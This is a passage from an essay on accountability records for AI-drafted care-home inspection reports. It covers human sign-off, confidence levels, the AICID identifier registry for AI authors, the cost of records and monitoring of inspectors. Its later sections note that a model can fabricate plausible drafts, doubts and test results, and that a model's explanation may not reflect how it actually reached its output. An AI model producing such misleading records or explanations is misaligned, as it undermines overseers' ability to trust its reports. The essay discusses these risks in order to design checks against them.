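Software is better than a tired inspector at copying passages, counting entries and noting versions and times, so it should fill in those fields automatically. The signer shouldn't be able to edit them.

The inspector has to adopt a claim in a separate step, because if the system enters her name when she exports the report as a PDF, her name shows only that she exported it. Software can log that she opened an entry but not that she understood it, so she has to write down what she concluded. Software can also search for evidence against its own draft, which may be one of its most useful functions, but a person has to decide how much that evidence matters.

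The National Intelligence University reports that ICD 203 didn't define confidence levels, so analysts and agencies used them inconsistently. A form should therefore ask for a confidence level and the reason for it. The inspector might have written "moderate, because the log shows what staff recorded and not what they did". Giving that reason would probably have led her to ask about paper sheets before the home had to complain.

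### Identifiers for AI systems

If many agencies use the same software, a shared identifier could help them trace its errors. Vidal and Monperrus (2026), in *AICID*, propose one for "AI scientists", systems that can generate complete research papers. They model it on ORCID, a number that distinguishes human researchers who share a name. Each AI system would have a public record listing its model and version, its published works and a human operator. The operator would have to log in with an ORCID to register the system. If a paper turned out to contain invented data, a journal could use the record to identify the operator.

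A prototype of the registry already issues identifiers and profile pages, and Vidal and Monperrus would like a nonprofit to run it. They see a need for the registry partly because of their own Project Rachel, in which an automated author published more than a dozen papers and was invited to review for a journal. An editor could not have learned from the usual databases that "Rachel" wasn't a person.

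The proposal depends on operators being honest. Vidal and Monperrus suggest that journals could use a declared identifier to reject papers by AI authors, but then an operator who wants to publish has a good reason not to declare one. Operators may also keep the same identifier after changing the underlying model. Since one identifier could then cover systems with quite different faults, a claim-level record would still need the model version.

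The operator is also not necessarily the person who adopted a claim. If inspection software had a similar identifier, the care home might use it to find the technician who installed the software, but who knows nothing about the entry for 19 March. The identifier would be more useful for finding every report drafted with version 4.2.

### The cost of keeping records

If a report makes 40 claims and the inspector spends five minutes on the human entries for each, she needs more than three extra hours. She may rush, and the agency would then have longer forms but no better checking.

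Flemyng and colleagues want reviewers to consider who will use a review, how much error is acceptable in it and how to reduce the risk. Stoyanov and Ilieva want more documentation for central claims than for routine wording. According to Pangea Research, the American standard on open sources likewise requires full sourcing for an analytic assessment but much less for a daily media summary.

The agency could let software record the passages and versions for all 40 claims, and require human entries only for the perhaps six that could lead to the home losing its licence or its residents. Those entries would take half an hour, plus the time to read the sources. The inspector should open every source for those six claims, because a spot check leaves most errors uncorrected. The agency would need to set the selection rule in advance, because a hurried inspector will be tempted to call an awkward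 claim minor. The home should also be able to demand a full record of any claim it disputes.

In an emergency, the record can come later. ICD 206 allows analysts to issue an urgent report without full sourcing if they reissue it with the sourcing within 30 days. An inspector who finds residents in danger could likewise act before completing the record, although 30 days would be a long time to leave a home closed by mistake.

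AI could also do some of the checking. Flemyng and colleagues cite an estimate that a person who screens study abstracts alone has a 13% risk of excluding a relevant study, and suggest AI as a second reviewer. A second program could compare each claim with its cited passage and flag the date 19 March for the inspector. It might miss the same errors as the first program, so the case for adding it as a check is stronger than the case for removing a person.

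### Watching the people who check

A log of when inspectors open files would let a manager rank the inspectors by speed. Inspectors who know this may open every file without reading any. Jing addresses this worry in a footnote, saying that a public record doesn't require every prompt or private note and shouldn't become continuous surveillance of individuals.

An agency could log which sources people opened and what they concluded, but not their keystrokes, and bar managers from using the log to set targets. California, for example, requires police to keep the first AI draft of a report, which preserves what the software wrote without timing an officer's typing. Reading times are harder to leave out, because two seconds spent on a 60-page care plan is good evidence that the reviewer approved it without reading it. One compromise is to record reading times but release an individual's only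 to whoever decides a formal challenge.

A record can protect inspectors too. If it shows that a manager allowed ten minutes for the whole report, the agency will find it harder to blame only the person who signed. An inspector also needs a safe way to object when a manager wants her to adopt a claim she doubts. The US Office of the Director of National Intelligence has an ombuds, an independent official to whom intelligence analysts can complain in confidence about bias or political pressure. They normally have to try their own agency's procedures first, unless they think those wouldn't keep the complaint confidential.

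### Records written to look good

Jing compares a finished text to an athlete's performance. An athlete can't fake the training behind the performance, but a language model can write the drafts, comments and test results that supposedly led to the text. The inspector could ask a model to fill in her part of the form with thoughtful doubts and moderate confidence.

Longer logs won't solve this. Jing notes that a log may show only that a system ran, not how the evidence changed anyone's judgment. Letting outsiders test the entries against something the signer doesn't control, such as the home's own copy of the log, helps more. To write a correct note about 19 March, somebody or something has to compare the entry with the claim. If a model does this for the inspector, the error is removed from the report, but the record misrepresents who did the checking. The agency would still have to question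 the inspector in person to find out whether she could defend the claim herself.

A related objection is that a model's explanation of its output may not reflect how it reached its conclusion. Stoyanov and Ilieva acknowledge this, but would still have a model record its intermediate steps as it works, so that the researcher can go through them in order and ask for more detail where a step seems doubtful. If asked why it cited 19 March, the inspector's software might reply that staff had failed to complete the check on time, whether or not that affected its choice.

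This matters less for the home than it may seem, because the inspector can treat the explanation as another draft claim and compare it with the entry. If the entry shows that a check was late, it was not missed, however the software came to select it. The agency does need to know how the software behaves, because the same fault may affect other homes. A plausible explanation could mislead the agency, which would learn more from testing the software on invented logs.
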